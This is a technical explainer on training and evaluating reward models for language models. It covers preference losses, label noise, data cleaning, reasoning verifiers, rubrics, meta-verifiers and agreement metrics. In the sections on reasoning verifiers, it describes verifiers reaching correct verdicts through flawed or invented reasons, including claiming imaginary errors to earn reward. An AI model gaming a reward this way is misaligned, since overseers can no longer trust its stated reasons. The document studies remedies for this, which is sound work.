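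Training can also include absolute judgments of quality. The verifier in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* gives a probability to each rating from 1 to 9, and training raises the chance that the preferred response is rated above the rejected one. In a second version, labels of bad, normal and good steer the ratings towards 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9. Expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, was 26.7% for the untrained 32-billion-parameter model, 10.6% after training on comparisons, and 5.2% with the quality labels added. GPT-4o helped check the reference labels, so human judgment was not the only standard.

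### What a split vote should teach

Suppose ten people compare two answers, A and B, and seven prefer A. The verifier's scores match that split when A's score exceeds B's by ln(70/30) ≈ 0.85. Training on all ten votes changes this gap in proportion to 0.7 − σ(gap), where σ is the logistic function, so the gap settles at about 0.85, where the change is zero.

If the team keeps only the majority label, the pull to widen the score gap is still 0.3 at a gap of 0.85, and it never quite reaches zero. The gap keeps widening until something else stops it, such as the end of training or conflicting labels on similar pairs. A ten-to-nothing vote would have produced the same label, so the verifier cannot learn from the labels which of the two pairs had the close vote.

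Most datasets contain many similar pairs with a few votes each. In these datasets, using a single vote per pair can preserve the split in opinion better than using the majority vote. If people divide 70 to 30 on each of a thousand similar pairs, one vote per pair gives about 700 labels one way and 300 the other, and the best-fitting gap is still 0.85. Majorities of three would give about 784 and 216, which raises the gap to 1.29, and majorities of five would raise it to 1.64. The larger gap is more accurate if the minority votes were mistakes, but it overstates the preference if those people really preferred the other answer.

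*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues for training on the full distribution of votes, because persistent disagreement among experts often reflects real ambiguity in the item. A team can train on the vote proportions directly or sample individual votes. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) shows that the two methods have the same objective on average, but that sampling makes each update noisier, especially where people disagree. Both papers study ordinary classification, but their reasoning should apply to preference comparisons, since a comparison is a classification with two classes.

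A smaller benefit of proportions is that they make tied pairs usable. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the inability to represent ties among the limitations of Bradley-Terry, and many teams drop tied pairs. With a target of 50%, a tied pair pulls the two scores together.

### One published recipe

A scoring verifier usually starts as a language model that can already chat. It reads the prompt and the answer, and its last layer produces a long list of numbers, the hidden representation, that summarises them. In a chatbot, a further layer turns this list into probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word). A scoring verifier replaces that layer with a linear head, which multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to get the score. Scoring an answer this way takes about as much computation as generating one token.

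In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), Wang, Lee and colleagues at Nvidia built such a verifier by adding a linear head to Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model, and training it on 82,000 pairs. These included about 10,000 pairs from HelpSteer2 and 36,000 from HelpSteer3, after the team removed about 4,000 ties from HelpSteer3.

The rest included pairs that no person had compared. To make these, the team had a model rewrite a prompt to be slightly off topic and a stronger model answer the rewritten prompt. They labeled that answer the loser and a weaker model's answer to the original prompt the winner. The verifier therefore had to learn to prefer a plainer answer that addressed the prompt over a polished one that didn't. Asking strong models to write subtly wrong answers did not work.

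The team trained for one pass through the data, or about 320 updates, with batches of 256 pairs and a learning rate of 0.000002. Longer training gave worse results. They tested their verifiers on RewardBench, a public set of 2,985 tasks that each pair a better answer with a worse one.

| Starting model | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 93.2% |
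| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 93.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 95.2% |
| WorldPM-72B | 94.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, non-thinking mode | 91.7% |
| Qwen3-14B, thinking mode | 46.4% |

Larger models did better, and smaller ones relied more on an answer's style. WorldPM, a version of the 72-billion-parameter model already trained on about 15 million preference pairs, led early on, but the ordinary version caught up and slightly overtook it. Qwen3, a newer family of reasoning models, was a worse starting point than Qwen2.5 at the same size, and in thinking mode it ended up below chance. Wang, Lee and colleagues suspect that Qwen3's training had focused on mathematics and code at the expense of general preferences.

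The lack of a pass mark also caused them a problem. They wanted to penalise answers that mixed languages, but the scores have no floor, so no fixed penalty score is sure to be low enough. They therefore gave each such answer the lowest score in the batch minus 10.

### Ratings instead of comparisons

A verifier can also learn by regression from ratings of single answers. Training reduces the squared error between the rating it predicts and the one annotators gave, so its scores keep the meaning of the rating scale. On HelpSteer2's scale, for example, 4 is perfectly helpful and 0 is not helpful. A team can therefore set a threshold directly, though what that threshold means depends on how the annotators interpreted each rating.

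For years nobody could tell whether it was better to train a verifier on ratings or on comparisons, because the available datasets held only one or the other. Wang and colleagues could test this because HelpSteer2-Preference holds both for the same answers. They trained both kinds of verifier from the same 70-billion-parameter model.

Annotators rated the strength of each preference from 1 (slightly better) to 3 (much better), but the plain Bradley-Terry loss ignores these ratings. Two variants use them. The margin loss subtracts the strength from the gap between the two answers' scores before calculating the loss, so a "much better" answer has to outscore the other by about 3 more to get the same loss. The scaled loss multiplies each pair's loss by its strength, as if a "much better" pair appeared in the data three times.

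| Training | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0% |
| Regression on five ratings, including helpfulness | 92.4% |
| Comparisons, plain loss | 91.5% |
| Comparisons, margin loss | 91.5% |
| Comparisons, scaled loss | 92.7% |
| Helpfulness ratings first, then comparisons with scaled loss | 93.7% |

The best versions of the two methods scored about the same, since the 0.3-point gap between them is roughly nine tasks on this benchmark. Using the strength of preference mattered more than the choice between ratings and comparisons. Combining the two methods worked best, and a further adjustment raised the combined score to 94.1%. That adjustment moved the parameters further in the direction they had moved during the second stage. The team chose the scaling factor after trying nearly thirty values, so some of the 0.4-point gain from this adjustment may be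 luck.

Ratings and comparisons help each other because ratings set the level of the scores and comparisons separate answers that got the same rating. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) proves that a verifier whose scores are close to the true ratings must also predict comparisons well. The logistic curve has a slope of at most 1/4, so an error of 0.4 in the gap between two scores changes the predicted probability by at most 0.1. The reverse does not hold, because a verifier can predict every comparison correctly even if all its scores are 100 points too high.

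### A model's own probabilities

A language model can score answers without a separate head because it already assigns a probability to any answer. After training the model on preferences, one can divide an answer's new probability by its probability before that training, take the logarithm, and multiply by a constant to get the score. Researchers call this an implicit reward model, and a model with a separate head an explicit one.

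Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained explicit and implicit verifiers from the same language models, using the same data and Bradley-Terry loss. In one experiment, prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The researchers wrote four winning answers that agreed and four losing ones that disagreed. Both kinds of verifier learned to rank these perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased the answers, the explicit verifiers still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit ones were right about 2% of the time.

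Guessing would have given 50%, so the implicit verifiers had learned something that made them do worse on the paraphrases. This happened because the probabilities at each position must add up to 1, so raising the probability of "Yes" lowers the probability of "Sure", which could have appeared there instead. Training the model to favour one wording can therefore lower its score for another wording with the same meaning.

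An explicit head avoids this. When it trains on one pair, the change in its score for some new answer is proportional to

gradient weight × (similarity to the winner − similarity to the loser)

where the gradient weight is the 0.31 of the worked example, and similarity is the inner product of the hidden representations. These representations largely encode meaning, so a paraphrase of the winner gains along with it. The formula assumes that training changes only the head, but the experiments trained the whole model and the pattern held.

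In more realistic tests, Razin and colleagues trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on a general chat dataset, then paraphrased the test answers or translated them into French and Spanish. The explicit verifiers were again usually more accurate. But when the subject changed from chat to mathematics or code, the implicit verifiers did as well or better.

The researchers also ruled out the popular explanation that implicit verifiers perform poorly because they have to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. They trained an implicit and an explicit verifier to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. The implicit verifier was right on 99.3% of test pairs and the explicit one on 98.0%, but the implicit verifier could not produce any correct cycles.

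The weakness of implicit verifiers comes from scoring an answer by the probability of its own words. A verifier can avoid this by asking a language model whether the answer is good and using the probability of "Yes" as the score. Razin and colleagues found that this kind of verifier behaves like an explicit one. Either is a safer choice than an implicit verifier if the policy's wording will drift during training.

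### Wrong labels

In Wu's experiment with swapped labels, random errors shrank the gaps between scores long before they ruined the ranking. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found similar resilience. Replacing half the training labels with random ones lowered accuracy on RewardBench from 84.3% to 75.7%. The expected damage therefore depends on how many labels in real datasets are wrong.

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimated this with Cleanlab, a tool that flags labels that look wrong given a model's predictions.

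| Dataset | Source of labels | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and models | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | A model | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

The two highest figures are hard to accept as error rates. For HH-RLHF, Pan and colleagues counted 321,600 items, exactly twice the 160,800 comparisons that Wu used. They seem to have split each pair into two answers and labelled the winner good and the loser bad. A poor answer that beat a worse one would then look mislabelled even though the annotator chose correctly.

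Honest disagreement also inflates such figures. If people split 70 to 30 on every pair, 30% of individual votes go against the majority, even though none of them is a mistake. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) sampled 300,000 labels from the Bradley-Terry model itself, and 33.6% of them favoured the lower-scoring answer. Performance still followed the same trend as with noiseless labels, though the theory predicts that the trend appears only with more comparisons.

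Low figures don't guarantee useful data either. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which a 7-billion-parameter model scored below 55% on RewardBench's harder chat questions, whether it was trained on UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF. Guessing would score 50%.

Noise-aware training is meant to limit the influence of wrong labels. The simplest method assumes that annotators flip a known share of labels at random and includes that flip rate in the predicted probability. With a 10% flip rate, the probability of the recorded choice becomes 0.9 × σ(gap) + 0.1 × σ(−gap). For a label that contradicts a gap of 3, the size of the loss gradient with respect to the gap drops from 0.95 to 0.26, because the loss now accounts for possible annotator error.

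Pan and colleagues' method instead leaves out the answers whose labels conflict most with those of answers similar in meaning. They tested it on the three datasets with few flagged labels. They reduced the ratings to good or bad, flipped 20% of the training labels and left the test labels unchanged. The table shows how much of the variation in the test labels each verifier explained.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Simple correction | Leaving out conflicts |
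|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 9% | 12% | 31% |
| UltraFeedback | 40% | 41% | 46% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 64% | 67% | 77% |

Policies trained with the resulting verifiers improved less. One 7-billion-parameter model's safety score on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, rose from 0.727 to 0.745, as judged by another language model. The verifiers were small networks on top of a frozen model, and they learned from single answers rather than comparisons. The label flips were artificial, whereas real errors probably cluster on close pairs. The results justify trying noise-aware training on a messy dataset, though the gains may be smaller there.

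### Cleaning forty million pairs

The alternative is to fix the data. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give a reason to prefer this in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. Among the verifiers they tested that started from one 27-billion-parameter model, every variant with a modified loss did worse on average than the original. They kept the plain Bradley-Terry loss and gathered 40 million preference pairs from public datasets. Many of the labels in those datasets came from language models.

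In the first stage, people and language models labelled pairs over eight rounds. Annotators checked a small set under a strict protocol. They had to use a search engine for factual claims, and they had a language model run any code. They could consult language models on other questions, but the final judgment had to be their own. Language models then labelled a much larger set, using similar human-checked pairs as examples in the prompt.

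The team trained a verifier on the models' labels and tested it on the human labels. Each mistake showed where the verifier needed more data, so the team fetched up to eight similar pairs from the unchecked pool for the next round. The team fetched four similar pairs when the verifier was right with 60% confidence, and only one when it was right with 90% confidence. This stage produced about a million pairs.

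The second stage involved no people. If the verifier's preference matched a pair's existing label, the pair could stay. If not, language models decided, again guided by human-checked examples. A second verifier, trained only on the human-checked pairs, provided a further test. In the end the team kept 26 million pairs.

The resulting verifier, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 85.8% across seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8% for the best earlier open verifier, which had 70 billion parameters. When the team swapped the winner and loser in the discarded pairs and added them to the training data, the average rose to 88.6%, so the original labels must often have been wrong.

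In an earlier version of the dataset, 12 million extra unchecked pairs did not improve on the starting verifier. With checking, about 290,000 pairs were enough to beat the best earlier model.

To find out what the people contributed, Liu and colleagues repeated the first round with different parts removed. The average score rose by 2.3 points with human filtering, but by only 0.1 when language models did the filtering alone, which could be chance. When the models were shown similar human-checked pairs, the score was 0.9 points higher than when they worked alone, so a modest number of human labels can improve many model labels.

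A further test varied what the annotators had to work with.

| What annotators had | Gain over the starting verifier |
|---|---|
| The conversation and two answers | 0.4 |
| Also a description of the task and guidelines for judging it | 1.1 |
| Also search engines, language models and the full protocol | 3.2 |

Each group of pairs came from a different subset of the data, and the choice of subset alone made verifiers differ by up to 0.6 points. The 0.4-point difference may therefore not be a real effect. People who only read two answers and picked one added about as little as the language models did alone. Most of the benefit came from giving people the means to check the answers.

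This also makes it harder to separate human labels from model labels, since the most valuable human judgments were ones that people made with a model's help. The finding about language models working alone is probably out of date, too. Liu and colleagues suggested that their models may have been too weak for the job, and a team repeating the test with current models could well see a larger gain.

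## Training a verifier that explains its verdict

A scoring verifier may give one answer 2.0 and another 1.2 without explaining why. A reasoning verifier generates text that gives its reasons and then its verdict, so it needs no separate scoring head, and developers can train it with the methods they use for other language models.

### From labels to analyses

Most preference data contains no analyses for a verifier to learn from, so developers often have a language model write them and keep the ones that reach the right verdict. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) did this for mathematics in *AgentV-RL*. They sampled eight solutions to each problem and had a language model check each one step by step, running Python code for calculations and ending with a verdict of true or false. They kept only the checks with correct verdicts.

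They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model to imitate 15,000 of these checks. At each point in a check, the model predicts the next token, and the loss is −ln of the probability it gave the actual next token. The loss excludes the output of the Python code, because the verifier reads that output rather than writing it.

A verifier trained by imitation learns what a check looks like, but not which of its own checks go wrong. To teach it this, Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning on another 50,000 examples. The verifier wrote several checks of each solution and received +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. Yang and colleagues describe RM-R1, a verifier that similarly learns from both another model's reasoning and rewards for correct verdicts.

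With preference data, the human label takes the place of the known answer. Suppose a tenant asks the housing chatbot how long her landlord has to return her deposit, and the legal limit is 14 days. Answer A is warm and well organised but says 30 days. Answer B says 14 days and suggests sending a letter. Annotators preferred B. The verifier reads the question and both answers and writes eight different analyses, of which six choose B and two choose A. Training then uses group relative policy optimisation, with the verifier in the policy's place:

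1. Each analysis that chose B gets a reward of 1, and each that chose A gets 0.
2. With a mean reward of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.43, the normalised rewards are +0.58 for the six correct analyses and −1.73 for the two wrong ones.
3. The update makes every token in the six analyses more likely and every token in the two less likely, in proportion to these numbers.

Two safeguards keep the update small. Clipping removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set amount, such as 20%, in one update. A penalty discourages the verifier from drifting far from its starting point.

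Zhang and colleagues tested their verifier by having it pick one of 128 solutions to each problem in MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. It picked a correct solution 79.0% of the time, while the best verifier that gave each solution a single score, a 70-billion-parameter model, did so 55.4% of the time. That comparison overstates the reasoning verifier's advantage, because many of the other verifiers were trained on general preferences rather than mathematics. A 7-billion-parameter verifier that scored each step of a solution reached 70.2%, and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in thinking mode reached 72.4% without any of the reasoning verifier's training.

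### Right verdict, wrong reason

In the deposit example, suppose only two of the six analyses with the correct verdict point out the wrong deadline. Two others cite B's shorter length as the reason to prefer it, and the last two describe A as rude, which it isn't. All six get the same +0.58, so training reinforces the false claim of rudeness as strongly as the correct observation about the deadline.

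A verifier can often reach the correct verdict by luck because there are only two to choose from. If it reasoned correctly about 60% of pairs and chose at random on the rest, it would be right 80% of the time, and a quarter of its correct verdicts would be luck. A correct answer to a mathematics problem is better evidence of good reasoning, because bad reasoning rarely produces the right number.

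Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, describe a request for advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. A human expert preferred response B because response A left out the product's name and exceeded the limit. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, also chose B. o3 identified both faults and matched three of the expert's four points, while the smaller o3-mini matched none. It praised B for using emoji and for labelling its advertisements "Under 100 Characters", so it might well have accepted the same label on advertisements that were too long.

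Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, measured how often models reach correct verdicts for flawed reasons by comparing their reasons with those of human annotators. The reasons were flawed in 26% of correct verdicts for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1. These are 2025 models, and the measure probably overstates the problem, because it counts a valid point as a flaw if the annotator didn't mention it.

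Rewarding only the verdict can still teach a verifier to check carefully if getting the verdict right depends on careful checking. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a verifier that labels each step of a solution as well as the outcome, but is rewarded only for the outcome. If the verifier can't predict the outcome without following the steps, analyses that follow them will earn more reward. This is more likely with a long derivation than with two chatbot answers, where tone or length may be enough to guess the winner.

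### Learning from people's written reasons

One remedy is to use human critiques, the reasons that annotators write alongside their choices. Wang and colleagues use these critiques as a standard for the verifier's own analyses instead of having the verifier imitate them.

One experiment compared two automatic ways to check an analysis, using 49 analyses labelled as sound or flawed. When asked directly whether the analysis was correct, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right answer 73% of the time. Having it compare the analysis with the main arguments in the human critique raised this to 92%. For the cheaper GPT-5 mini, accuracy rose from 49% to 86%. The differences are large, though the sample is small and newer models may need less help.

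The comparison produces an F1 score, which combines the share of the verifier's points that match the human's with the share of the human's points that the verifier found. Using only the second share would reward a verifier for listing every fault it could think of. A wrong verdict receives 0, and a correct one receives 1, plus a bonus of up to 1 if its F1 score is above 0.5.

With the largest bonus, the two analyses that noticed the wrong deadline would get a reward of 2, the four lucky ones 1, and the two wrong ones 0. The mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so the values used in the update become +1.41, 0 and −1.41, and the update no longer reinforces the lucky analyses.

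Few datasets contain human critiques, so Wang and colleagues trained a second model to predict the bonus reward for pairs that have only a preference label. They had to keep updating it during training because its accuracy fell as the verifier's analyses changed. Giving the bonus only to pairs with human critiques worked worse than giving no bonus.

The bonus raised a 7-billion-parameter verifier's average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 61.6% to 63.4%. The paper reports 64.8% for the version with the bonus, but that isn't the average of its seven results. Each training step took 26% longer with the bonus. The verifier trained with it used words such as "incorrect" and "unusable" more often, while the version trained only on verdicts used "comprehensive" and "clear" more often.

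Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, tested this method on two other models and found almost no benefit over rewarding verdicts alone. They argue that reducing a critique to one similarity score loses most of its detail. Their method, EnGRICH, instead turns each critique into a list of key points. For the deposit question, the points might be that A gives the wrong deadline, B gives the right one, and only B suggests a next step.

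One component writes the key points for each pair, and another marks whether the verifier's analysis matches, misses or misstates each point. The score is

2 × matched / (2 × matched + missed + 2 × misstated)

An analysis that covers three of the four points and misses the last scores 6/7, or 0.86. If it gets the last point wrong instead, it scores 6/8, or 0.75. As before, only analyses with a correct verdict earn this bonus.

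The component that writes key points first learned from 12,000 pairs with human critiques. It then kept learning during the verifier's training, which also included 48,000 pairs with only preference labels. On those pairs, it received more reward when analyses with correct verdicts scored higher against its key points than analyses with wrong verdicts.

EnGRICH also makes use of groups in which every analysis reached the wrong verdict. The verifier would otherwise learn nothing from these groups, because their rewards are all equal. EnGRICH picks one analysis, gives the verifier the key points that analysis missed or misstated, and has the verifier try again without telling it the right verdict. If the new analysis reaches the right verdict, it replaces the old one, so the rewards in the group differ.

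| Training method | Average accuracy, Qwen3-4B | Average accuracy, Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| Imitating human critiques | 61.4% | 65.2% |
| Rewarding correct verdicts | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| Adding a bonus for similarity to critiques | 66.3% | 67.2% |
| EnGRICH | 69.2% | 70.3% |

On the larger model, 17% of EnGRICH's correct verdicts came with unreliable reasons, compared with 26% when Li and colleagues removed the key-point bonus. The component that writes key points also needed to keep learning after its initial training on human critiques. When it did not, average accuracy fell to 66.7%, slightly below the result from rewarding verdicts alone.

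In Wu's experiment with swapped choices, people often wrote plausible reasons for choices they hadn't made. Such reasons can still help train a verifier if the faults they describe are real. If an annotator points out a wrong deadline in one answer, the verifier can learn to look for wrong deadlines even if the annotator really chose the other answer for its tone. But if the fault isn't real, the verifier learns to report faults that don't exist.

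### When rubrics mislead

A rubric can also guide the verifier by telling it what to check before it decides. Writing one for every question is expensive, so developers would like the model to write its own. In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) tested whether this helps, using difficult pairs from RM-Bench, a benchmark in which the worse answer often has the more attractive style.

GPT-5 rated the rubrics each model wrote. The table covers 300 pairs for which a model produced at least one good rubric and one bad one.

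| Rubric given to the verifier | Accuracy, Tulu3-8B | Accuracy, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
| Random | 48.3% | 62.4% |
| High-quality | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| Low-quality | 39.6% | 49.3% |

Random rubrics made little difference on average, but bad ones led verifiers to wrong verdicts they would otherwise have avoided. For the deposit question, the rubric item "Does the answer give the correct legal deadline?" would help, while "Is the answer warm and well organised?" would favour the wrong answer. GPT-5's ratings depended on how well a rubric separated the preferred answer from the rejected one, which accounts for part of the gap in the table.

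Kawabata and Sugawara use preference labels to find out which rubrics help. Their method, C2, has a model write 16 rubrics for a pair of answers and measures how each one changes the model's confidence in the preferred answer. Suppose the model gives that answer a 60% chance without a rubric. A rubric that raises this to 80% counts as helpful, and one that lowers it to 30% counts as misleading. A rubric that lowers it to 55% is neither, because the verdict is still correct. C2 keeps the most helpful and the most misleading rubric for each pair.

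The rubric writer learns from these by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a preferred output more probable relative to a rejected one without a separate reward model. Reinforcement learning trains the verifier, rewarding it for choosing the right answer and for recognising whether a rubric is helpful or misleading. In use, the verifier judges again without the rubric if it classifies the rubric as misleading.

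On four benchmarks, C2 raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy to 78.5%, from 74.7% for a reasoning verifier without rubrics. This matched the 78.4% that the reasoning verifier reached when given rubrics from a model four times as large. The weaker Tulu3-8B improved from 55.0% to 58.3%, far short of the 70.4% it reached with the larger model's rubrics. The preference labels came from UltraFeedback, where a model did the labelling, so these results don't show how well the method works with human labels.

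Learning to reject bad rubrics was important. When the share of bad rubrics rose from 10% to 90%, the ordinary Qwen3-8B verifier's accuracy fell from 73% to 52%, while C2's fell only from 76% to 70%. C2 uses about 2.5 times as many tokens as a single analysis, but it beat an ordinary verifier that used the same number of tokens on repeated analyses and a majority vote. However, weaker models may also reject useful rubrics. When 90% of the rubrics were good, the ordinary Tulu3 verifier did slightly better than C2.

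### Checking whether the reported faults are real

A third remedy is to have another model check the verifier's reasons. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) used this check to train a verifier for mathematical proofs, which often have no final number to compare with a known answer.

They collected 17,503 problems from mathematics contests and had a model write proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of these proofs 1 if they were complete and rigorous, 0.5 if the logic was sound but had minor errors or gaps, and 0 if they had a fatal flaw. The verifier learned to list a proof's faults and then predict its score. Its reward was

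format × (1 − |predicted score − expert score|)

where format is 1 if the response contains both an evaluation and a score, and 0 otherwise. Predicting 0.5 for a proof that deserves 0 therefore earns half the reward.

This reward has the same weakness as rewarding a preference verdict. If a proof deserves 0.5 because it skips a case, the verifier can earn full reward by predicting 0.5 and complaining about an imaginary error in the algebra. To prevent this, the mathematicians also scored the verifier's analyses, again as 0, 0.5 or 1. A meta-verifier, a model that checks another verifier's analyses, learned from these scores to judge whether the reported faults exist and justify the predicted score. The verifier's reward became

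format × (1 − |predicted score − expert score|) × meta-verifier's score

If the meta-verifier recognises that the error is imaginary and gives the analysis 0, the whole reward is now 0, even though the predicted score is right.

The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the predicted scores stayed the same. But the meta-verifier rated the quality, and the verifier had been trained to get high ratings from it, so experts might have found a smaller improvement in quality.

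Shao and colleagues then used the two kinds of checking to label new proofs. The verifier analysed each proof many times, and meta-verification checked any faults it reported. If meta-verification confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the proof its lowest score, the proof received that score. If it confirmed no faults, the proof received 1. The team discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. This process replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training, and its labels agreed well with experts' judgments in quality checks.

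Repeated analyses help because checking a reported fault is easier than finding one. If a single analysis has a 10% chance of detecting a subtle error, 64 independent analyses would all miss it only about 0.1% of the time. If the verifier lacks the knowledge needed to detect that kind of error, though, all 64 may miss it.

The team trained a proof-writing model against the verifier and taught it to check its own work. For the hardest problems, it wrote 64 proofs, analysed each 64 times, and revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds or until a proof passed all 64 checks. Mathematicians judged the final proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition where the best human score was 90. These results come from the whole system, so they don't show how much the meta-verifier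 contributed.

*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes a later proof verifier that also learns from a meta-verifier's score and accepts a proof only if it passes all eight separate checks. It reached an F1 score of 82.1, well above GPT-5.5 at a very high reasoning setting. With eight required passes, the verifier accepts fewer bad proofs but also rejects more good ones. If each check independently rejected 5% of good proofs, eight checks would reject about 34% of them.

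For preferences, *Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) checks analyses without expert scores or human critiques. The researchers argue that a reason can be valid even if it differs from the annotator's. Their method, DeCert, scores whether the analysis makes accurate claims, covers the important differences between the answers, and supports its own verdict. It multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root, so a very low score on one pulls the result down even if the others are high.

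Sun and colleagues then used DPO to train verifiers to prefer correct verdicts over wrong ones and, where every sampled verdict was correct, better reasons over worse ones. Qwen3-8B trained this way reached 76.2% accuracy on RM-Bench, compared with 73.5% when trained on verdicts alone. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, it reached 52.0%, compared with 48.3%. The method avoids the cost of human critiques, but it relies on language models to identify which differences matter, so the verifier can learn their mistakes.

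### Cost, accuracy and a hybrid

In *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a hybrid model that gives a quick verdict on easy pairs and writes an analysis for harder ones. They first trained Qwen3-8B to choose A or B with its first token, using the Bradley-Terry loss. They then used reinforcement learning to teach the same model to write an analysis whenever the word "tie" follows the prompt.

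In use, the model always makes the quick choice first. It then writes an analysis if two measures of confidence are both below their cut-offs. The first is the gap between the probabilities of A and B, and the second falls when other tokens also have substantial probabilities. Each cut-off is the measure's average on training pairs that the model judged correctly.

The table compares the hybrid with its two modes and with Skywork-Reward-V2, a scoring verifier from the same model family. The times are for one pair at a time on one processor.

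| Verifier | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Time per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 93.7% | 82.6% | 73.4% | – |
| Quick choice only | 87.5% | 80.3% | 65.1% | 0.12 s |
| Always writes an analysis | 91.9% | 88.2% | 72.4% | 26 s |
| Hybrid | 92.0% | 87.9% | 73.0% | 19 s |

Reasoning does not always make a verifier more accurate. The scoring verifier did slightly better on two of the three benchmarks, while reasoning helped most on RM-Bench, where style is a poor guide to which response is better. But the scoring verifier was trained on more than 20 million pairs, and the hybrid on only 20,000. A team with little preference data may therefore get more from a reasoning verifier, provided it starts with a model that already reasons well.

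A verifier's performance also depends on its size. Among those Wang and colleagues tested, scoring verifiers did better than the team's own reasoning verifier at around 8 billion parameters. The reasoning verifier improved a lot at 32 billion, where it slightly outperformed a scoring verifier with 70 billion. The verifiers came from different model families and were trained on different data, so size doesn't explain the whole difference.

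The hybrid matched the accuracy of full reasoning and took 27% less time on average. It took 44% less time on RewardBench but only 10% less on the harder JudgeBench, where it rarely stopped early. Across all three benchmarks, it accepted the quick choice for 39% of pairs, and about 4% of those choices were wrong. Writing an analysis would have corrected fewer than a third of these errors.

An analysis can also lead the model to abandon a correct choice. On JudgeBench, the analysis corrected a wrong quick choice in 26% of pairs but replaced a correct one with a wrong one in 18%. Picking the better mode for each pair would have given 90% accuracy, so Wu and colleagues see better routing between the modes as the main opportunity for improvement.

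The main advantage of a written analysis is that a person can check it. When a scoring verifier rejects an answer about deposits, a reviewer has to look for the fault, but a reasoning verifier might write that the answer gives 30 days instead of 14, which the reviewer can check against the law. However, the stated reason may not have produced the verdict, and it can be false even when the verdict is correct. Even with EnGRICH, about one correct verdict in six came with unreliable reasons.

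A reasoning verifier would be suitable for checking single answers from the tenants' chatbot before release. Checking 500 answers a day at 26 seconds each would take less than four hours on one processor, and staff could review the reasons for rejected answers. A hybrid would save time if most answers were easy to judge, but it would give no reasons for its quick verdicts. The team would still need to train the verifier to assess single answers, since the one in the table only compares pairs.

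Training the chatbot could require far more verdicts. A run of 100 updates, each using eight answers to each of 64 questions, produces 51,200 answers. At the speeds in the table, quick scores would take less than two hours and written analyses more than two weeks, although processing many answers at once would shorten both. A scoring verifier is the natural first choice for this training, especially since a reasoning verifier that is more accurate on test pairs can still train a worse policy. A reasoning verifier is worth the extra time when a quick score misses important faults, as with a long proof.

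## Measuring how closely the verifier agrees with people

A team has to check how often any verifier it trains agrees with people. The most obvious measure is accuracy, the share of the verifier's verdicts that match people's. Because a useless verifier can have high accuracy, researchers also report several other measures.

### What each measure counts

Suppose the tenants' chatbot team has a verifier that passes or rejects one answer at a time. The team runs it on 1,000 answers that a panel has already judged.

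| | Panel accepted | Panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier passed | 270 | 140 |
| Verifier rejected | 30 | 560 |

Sensitivity is the share of good answers that the verifier passes, here 270 out of 300, or 0.90. Specificity is the share of bad answers that it rejects, 560 out of 700, or 0.80. Many papers instead give the share of good answers rejected (the false negative rate, here 0.10) and the share of bad answers passed (the false positive rate, here 0.20). Precision is the share of passed answers that are good, 270 out of 410, or 66%. Accuracy is 830 out of 1,000, or 83%.

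Cohen's kappa allows for agreement by chance. The panel accepts 30% of answers and the verifier passes 41%. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would accept 0.30 × 0.41 = 12.3% of answers and both would reject 0.70 × 0.59 = 41.3%, so they would agree on 53.6%. Kappa is how far the verifier gets from there towards perfect agreement:

(0.83 − 0.536) / (1 − 0.536) = 0.63

Sensitivity and specificity each measure the verifier's accuracy on one kind of answer, good or bad. The other three measures also depend on the proportion of good answers, as the table shows for a single verifier.

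| Share of answers that are good | Precision | Accuracy | Accuracy of rejecting everything | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 85% | 50% | 0.70 |
| 30% | 66% | 83% | 70% | 0.63 |
| 5% | 19% | 80.5% | 95% | 0.25 |

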